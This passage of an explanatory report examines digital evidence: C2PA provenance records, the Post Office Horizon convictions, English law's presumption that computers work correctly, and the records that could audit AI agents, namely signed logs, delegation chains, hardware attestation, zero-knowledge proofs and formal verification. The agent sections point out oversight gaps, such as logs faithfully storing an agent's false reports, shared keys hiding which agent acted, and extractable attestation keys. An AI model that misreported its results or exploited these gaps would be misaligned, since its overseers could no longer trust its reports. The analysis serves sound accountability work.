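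The rule also does nothing for genuine pictures. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) wants to sign its real footage. According to TV Technology's *AFP, Dalet To Collaborate On News Video Provenance, Authenticity*, it is building a trial system with the software company Dalet, due in early 2027, that would deliver video to broadcasters with a record of its origin.

### Decisions a record can settle

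| Question | Can the record settle it? | Who decides otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Did this file come from this newsroom, unaltered? | Yes, if the newsroom signed it and the recipient knows its certificate | An editor, if the check fails |
| Did this AI tool make the picture? | Usually, if a trusted record survives | An editor or investigator |
| When did the photographer take it? | Partly, since a time-stamp gives only the latest possible date | An editor or a court |
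| Is the scene real and the caption true? | No | An editor |
| Does using it break copyright, privacy or libel law? | No | A court |
| Should a platform remove it? | No | A moderator, or a review board on appeal |

Software can check without human help whether a file matches its signature, because the check needs only the key and the file. C2PA's specification lets users keep an "address book" of certificates they trust. A broadcaster could confirm a news agency's certificate by phone, add it to the address book, and accept the agency's signed files automatically at any hour. This works better than asking an editor whether a file looks authentic, since an editor cannot see a changed pixel.

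If someone steals the agency's key, the thief's files will pass until the agency revokes the certificate and the broadcaster's software receives notice of the revocation, so the agency has to be accountable for everything signed with its key. The broadcaster should send a file that fails the check to a person instead of rejecting it, because resizing a picture for a website can break the hash just as forgery does.

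Editors still have to check pictures in other ways. A spokesperson for the American broadcaster Sinclair told TV Technology that provenance "does not replace the work of journalism". For the flood picture, an editor would phone the photographer, compare the street with other pictures and check the weather that day. A camera's record can help with these checks, for example by giving a location to look up.

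In court, a lawyer could use the record to answer a claim that somebody edited the picture after capture. A judge would still need a witness to explain what it shows, as with a signed log of an AI agent's actions.

A moderator has to decide whether a picture is permissible, which does not depend only on whether it is genuine. With a surviving origin record, the deepfake video of the Scottish councillor might have carried an AI label from the day it appeared, but the record could not have settled whether Meta should take the video down.

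## Audit trails as evidence: the Post Office Horizon system and AI agents

Horizon is the till and accounting software that the British Post Office began installing in its branches in 1999. The computer company Fujitsu ran the software, which used fixed rules rather than AI to add up the sales, cash deliveries and stock it recorded. For about 15 years, courts convicted branch managers based on its records. The records had safeguards against tampering, but the errors entered the accounts before those safeguards applied.

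### From a shortfall to a conviction

Most branches belonged to subpostmasters, self-employed people whose contracts made them repay losses caused by their own carelessness or error. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. At the end of an accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash and stock, and any amount missing was a shortfall. To carry on trading, the subpostmaster had to accept Horizon's figure and either make up the difference or agree to owe it. Some instead entered a false cash count, hoping the mistake would turn up later, and so signed accounts they knew were untrue.

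The Post Office could prosecute people itself, without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. Its evidence was often only Horizon's total, the cash count and the signed account, and nobody had to find the missing money. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting over about £36,000 after the Post Office dropped a charge of theft. Seema Misra denied stealing about £74,000 from a branch in Surrey, but a jury convicted her in 2010 and she went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed both convictions in 2021.

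In the seven years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year. The rate then rose by 766%, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*, which implies about 52 a year. The rise was a strong reason to examine the software, though it did not prove a fault, because a new accounting system might expose thefts that paper books had hidden. The Post Office kept prosecuting, and in 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of the convictions by statute.

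### What the audit store protected

Fujitsu copied the transactions from every counter to a central archive, the audit store. Each entry recorded the branch, counter, time and user's name. Entries were numbered in an unbroken sequence, so a gap or repeated number would reveal a deletion or duplicate. Checksums, and digital signatures after a 2010 redesign, showed whether data had changed on the way from the counter. Software then sealed each file with a hash, which Fujitsu recalculated when staff retrieved the file.

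Fujitsu employees described these checks in witness statements for the Post Office's prosecutions. A statement could describe the archive accurately and still mislead a court, because the statement covered only what happened to entries after Horizon had created them.

The archive held the best evidence, but subpostmasters could not search it themselves. The Post Office's contract limited how many retrievals it could request from Fujitsu in a year, and the Post Office often used less complete data when a branch disputed a shortfall.

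### False entries, properly stored

In October 2015 the manager of a branch at Dalmellington in Scotland scanned the barcode on a pouch containing £8,000 in cash. The screen did not move on, so the manager pressed Enter again, and Horizon recorded the same delivery four times. The accounts showed that the branch had received £32,000 when only £8,000 had arrived, which created a shortfall of £24,000. The Post Office corrected this error, and Fujitsu later found 112 duplicated deliveries over five years.

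All four Dalmellington entries would have passed the archive's tests, because each had its own sequence number and a valid signature, and none had changed after it was recorded. Someone who compared the barcodes would have seen the mistake immediately, since a pouch can arrive only once, but the seals and signatures did not cover what the entries meant.

Horizon could also attribute its own actions to a person. In 2012 it automatically reversed a telephone-bill payment at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, and the standard data made it look as if the subpostmaster had reversed the payment. In 2013 a Post Office fraud analyst warned that the same data could mislead people in prosecutions.

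Fujitsu's support engineers could also add entries from their own offices. In the older version of Horizon, they could insert one at a branch's counter so that it appeared to come from the branch. For years the Post Office denied that anyone could do this. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, described the practice in court, and Fujitsu witnesses who had disputed his account changed their evidence. Notes of a 2010 meeting about a separate fault, which affected about 60 branches, include writing a figure into the branches' accounts as one possible remedy, with a warning that this could raise questions of tampering. Post Office lawyers received a report on that fault days before Misra's trial, but the defence never saw it.

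The system archived and sealed inserted entries like any others. Better cryptography would not have helped, because the people adding the entries were authorised users.

### What the High Court found

A group of 555 subpostmasters sued the Post Office. The court had to decide whether Horizon was "robust", whether its faults could create discrepancies in branch accounts and what remote access Fujitsu had, according to a summary in the evidence of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry. Mr Justice Fraser gave the High Court's judgment on these points on 16 December 2019.

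Fraser found that faults in Horizon could produce false shortfalls and had done so many times. He said the Post Office's denials amounted to "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Experts for both sides had already agreed that there was strong evidence of 12 to 29 faults that left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser called the original version "not remotely robust". He found that the 2010 version was a little better but did not justify the Post Office's confidence in it, and that only the version introduced in 2017 was reasonably sound. He also found that Fujitsu's staff had been able to insert, change or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge.

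The subpostmasters were the first to suffer from the errors, losing savings, jobs and sometimes their liberty. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them. The Metropolitan Police is still leading a criminal investigation. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* reported that in 2026 the solicitors' regulator took Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's former chief lawyer, to a disciplinary tribunal. The regulator alleges that MacLeod failed to co-operate fully when the public inquiry asked for oral evidence. The allegation does not concern the prosecutions.

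### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made these prosecutions easier. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, consulted on dropping this requirement. Computer Weekly found that the Post Office's criminal lawyers supported the change and called the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint".

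Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year the Post Office began installing Horizon. That left an older common-law presumption, developed for mechanical instruments, that a machine was working unless there was evidence to the contrary. Such a presumption is meant to save "the time and expense of proving the obvious", according to *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze. In principle, a defendant needs only a little evidence of a fault to shift the burden back to the prosecution.

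In practice, the other side usually holds the evidence of a fault. Misra's lawyers could not point to a bug that the Post Office had not disclosed. In *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, Mason (2025) criticises the Law Commission for reasoning from breath-testing devices. A breathalyser makes one kind of measurement, and a technician can test it against a sample of known strength. Horizon linked thousands of branches, kept changing and had faults that appeared only when a user did something unusual, so a correct result one day was weak evidence that the next day's results would be correct.

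The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption from January to April 2025. When no reform had followed by the next spring, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed one in the House of Lords. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), her proposal would remove the presumption and make computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

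The government has long objected that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so any change to the burden of proof would slow prosecutions, according to a 2024 ministerial statement quoted by Parallel Parliament. Chakrabarti's wording partly addresses this objection, because prosecutors would have to prove reliability only when there was a reasonable challenge. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who has campaigned for the subpostmasters, cited the minister's own letter comparing other countries. French courts require proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and German courts require systems to meet formal test protocols. Criminal courts in both countries still function. The French requirement to prove both is relevant to Horizon, because its records might have passed the test for alteration but failed the one for reliability.

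Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment on 10 March 2026, expecting the government to act through court rules instead. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working correctly, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). It approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with the peers. The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026, mostly took effect on 5 October. It did not change the part on hearsay, where the draft belongs.

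Even if the draft takes effect, it will probably do little about faults like Horizon's. The committee's agenda describes it as encouraging compliance with conditions that statute already imposes. Under one of those conditions, when a machine's output depends on information a person supplied, the party relying on that output must prove that the information was accurate. At Dalmellington, that condition would have covered whether the manager scanned a real pouch, but not whether the software then counted the pouch four times, because the same statute preserves the presumption that a machine was properly set.

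Before Horizon, some branches used Capture, an accounting program that ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords in the same debate that the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over a Capture conviction (Parallel Parliament's transcript). The convicted woman has died, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

### Three linked entries

Horizon relied on sequence numbers and seals. A hash chain protects a log with fewer parts to trust. Each entry gets a link, which is a hash of the entry and the previous link. Real systems use SHA-256, which takes too long to work out by hand, so the toy hash in this example multiplies the previous link by 7, adds the amount in pounds and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from 135 and the first entry is £8,000, so the first link is 135 × 7 + 8,000 = 8,945, shortened to 945.

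| Entry | Amount | Link as recorded | Link if someone changes entry 1 to £7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Cash delivery | £8,000 | 945 | 445 |
| 2. The same delivery, recorded again by a fault | £8,000 | 615 | 115 |
| 3. Customer's deposit | £120 | 425 | 925 |

If a dishonest employee changes the first entry to £7,500 and pockets £500, the new amount no longer matches the link 945. Replacing that link with 445 makes the second link wrong, so the employee has to rewrite every later link. Even then, the change can be detected if somebody else has kept a copy of the final link, 425. Without an outside copy, whoever controls the whole log can rebuild it and leave no sign. The toy rule is easy to cheat because taking exactly £1,000 off an entry leaves its link the same, but nobody knows a practical way to change an entry without changing its link when the links are made with SHA-256.

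Entry 2 is false because the cash came only once, but 615 is still the correct link for it. An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 945, 615 and 425, which all match, and the branch still appears to be £8,000 short.

If the subpostmaster corrects the record by deleting the duplicate, the later links break just as they did for the thief, so an honest correction also looks like a crime. A sound system corrects the mistake by adding a fourth entry that cancels the second and records who made the correction and why, so both entries stay visible. The subpostmaster needs permission to add such an entry, or a quick way to reach someone who has it.

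### Four kinds of evidence about an AI agent

An AI agent can take hundreds of actions in an hour on someone's behalf, and people may later need to know what it did and who allowed it. Engineers have proposed several kinds of record to show this.

The simplest audit trail is a signed or sealed action log. In *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), the agent cannot change anything directly. It submits each action to a small trusted program, which checks the action against a list of things the agent may change, holds some actions for human approval and writes the result to the log. The log uses a tree of hashes instead of a chain, because checking one entry in a chain means recalculating all those before it. In a tree, software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains. Proving that a given entry is among 10,000 takes 14 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 448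 bytes.

The system delayed half of the actions by less than about 1.3 milliseconds, so a session of 1,000 actions would take a second or two longer. Zhang calls the system a proof of concept and has argued for its guarantees on paper, not with a machine-checked proof.

Zhang's log has two weaknesses familiar from the Horizon case. First, anyone with full control of the computer can stop the trusted program, rewrite the stored entries and rebuild the tree. Zhang excludes this attack from the guarantees, but on a company's own server, the person with full control may be the one whose conduct is in dispute. Second, when an agent runs a command, the log stores a hash of the result that the agent itself supplied, so if the agent reported a false result, the log would faithfully record it.

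A second kind of record links each action to the instruction behind it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to pay overdue bills under £10,000, and the agent passes a £9,000 bill to a second agent, which pays it. A complete record would link the manager's request, the permission each agent received, the details sent to the bank, the bank's reply and any approvals along the way. Each handover should narrow the permission, so the second agent should be able to pay only that bill.

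*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reviews the technical standards for identifying AI agents. OAuth 2.0, the common standard for letting one program act for a user in another, works well for a single handover, but no standard in use covers checking a chain of several. Only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as separate identities, and 45.6% run them on shared keys. A signature made with a key that ten agents share proves only that one of the ten acted, without showing which. The Horizon data from Lepton also failed to identify who had acted, and instead carried the name of a person who had done nothing.

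These linked records need little computing power, but they can compromise privacy because prompts and tool results may contain customers' details. A company can store hashes instead of the text and still prove later that a given prompt is the original, provided somebody still has the prompt. An approval in such a record shows that a person clicked, but the tests of Claude Code's users suggest that the person may not have read anything.

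Hardware attestation identifies the program that ran. A chip maker builds a secret key into each processor and publishes a certificate for it. When a protected program starts, the chip computes a hash of it. To check the program, a user sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number together with the hash, so nobody can replay an old answer. The user then compares the hash with the approved program's hash. If the hash also covers the model's files, the user knows which model is running.

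Attestation is the most mature of the newer techniques. Cloud companies sell it, and Apple has used it since 2024 on servers that handle some iPhone users' AI requests. In tests on Nvidia's H100 chips, the protected mode slowed most language-model queries by less than 7%. But whoever owns the building that houses a chip can gain physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers with physical access to current Intel server processors extracted the signing keys with equipment costing less than $1,000, which let them forge attestation reports. Attestation also doesn't show whether a program works correctly. At Dalmellington, it would have confirmed that the genuine Horizon program was running, but it would not have detected the program's bug.

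Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a particular model produced an output without revealing the model. A company first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). When the model answers, the company's software turns the whole calculation into a very large set of equations and produces a short proof that parameters matching the commitment satisfy them for that input and output. Anyone can check the proof quickly. A credit-scoring company such as SCHUFA could use one to show that it scored an applicant with the same secret model it uses for everybody else.

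Producing the proof takes a lot of computation. In 2024, a research system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, when the run itself normally takes seconds at most. Leading models are far larger. The method is practical for small models, such as a simple credit score, but is still being researched for large ones. The proof does not show that the applicant's data was right.

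| Record | What it proves | Cost | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or sealed action log | Nobody without control of the machine changed the recorded actions | About a millisecond per action in Zhang's system | Proven cryptography, early use for agents |
| Linked prompts, tools and approvals | Which request and permission led to an action | Little computing, more storage and privacy risk | Works for one handover, no standard for long chains |
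| Hardware attestation | A given program started on a genuine chip | Usually under 7% on Nvidia's H100 | On sale, weak against someone with physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model gave this output for this input | Minutes of proving for a run of seconds | Practical for small models, research for large ones |

### What a check can establish

Software can settle five kinds of question about a decision. Suppose an insurer keeps every kind of record described above, and its program refuses to pay for a $350 vitamin D test, as Cigna did for Nick van Terheyden.

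1. The record is unaltered. A hash chain with an outside copy of its last link shows that the refusal in the log is the one the program issued.
2. A known key signed it. The signature ties the refusal to the insurer, or to one employee if each has a separate key that nobody else can use.
3. A known program produced it. Attestation shows that the insurer's approved version was running and not a copy that somebody had changed.
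4. It is within written rules. A second program confirms that the test is not on the insurer's list for bone pain. It can do this only for rules precise enough to compute, which "medically necessary" is not.
5. The program is correct by a formal specification. A mathematical proof shows that it applies the list exactly as written to every possible claim.

The later checks depend on the earlier ones. A proof about a program is evidence about this refusal only if attestation shows that the same program ran, and the attestation is useless if someone could have edited the log afterwards. An outsider who receives only the proof has to trust that the same program ran and that nobody edited the log.

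Van Terheyden's refusal could pass all five, even though an outside reviewer later overruled it. The fraud findings from Michigan's MiDAS system would do nearly as well, because the software followed the agency's written rules.

### 123 verified libraries

The fifth check is the strongest, but until recently it took too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries (packages of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs because the original code didn't have the property to be proved.

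Such a proof starts from a property written in a formal language, for example that a program never reads memory outside the space it owns. A separate program, the proof checker, tests each small logical step of the proof. It rejects any wrong step, so it does not matter that an AI wrote the proof, and anyone can run the checker again. Zero-knowledge proofs share this advantage, but with a signed log or hardware attestation, an outsider has to trust whoever holds the key or made the chip.

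A proof also covers cases that testing cannot reach. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to try them all.

The property proved can be narrow. For one library, written for a type of processor called RISC-V, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs built from it, which do one thing at a time, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The proof does not cover faults that appear when two tasks run at once, inputs above the set size, or programs that run smoothly but return the wrong answer. For the programs and inputs it does cover, a human reviewer would add nothing by checking the code for memory errors again.

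People still have to choose which property to prove, and a plausible one can miss the fault that matters. Suppose someone had proved that each branch's balance in Horizon always equals the sum of its entries. That would have been true at Dalmellington even with the same pouch recorded as delivered four times. The useful property was that no pouch's barcode appears in more than one delivery, which takes one line to write down once somebody has thought of it.

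### Reasons and fairness

None of the five checks establishes why a model chose as it did. A log can preserve the model's explanation, and a signature can show that nobody edited it, but the explanation is another output and may leave out what determined the choice. An expert can trace the code of a fixed-rule program such as Horizon step by step, but in practice cannot trace a language model's parameters in the same way. A defendant who wanted to challenge the model's output would therefore need to test how it behaves on other cases.

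Fairness is harder to delegate to a checker because people disagree about what to check. Suppose a program predicts which defendants will reoffend in two groups of 100 people. In the first group, 50 people will reoffend, and in the second, 20 will.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 4 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 80% |
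| Share of harmless people flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses a fifth of the reoffenders in each. But people who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged if they are in the first group. As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect program cannot equalise all three figures.

In 2016, ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a risk score that Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult, wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups, and software could verify either figure.
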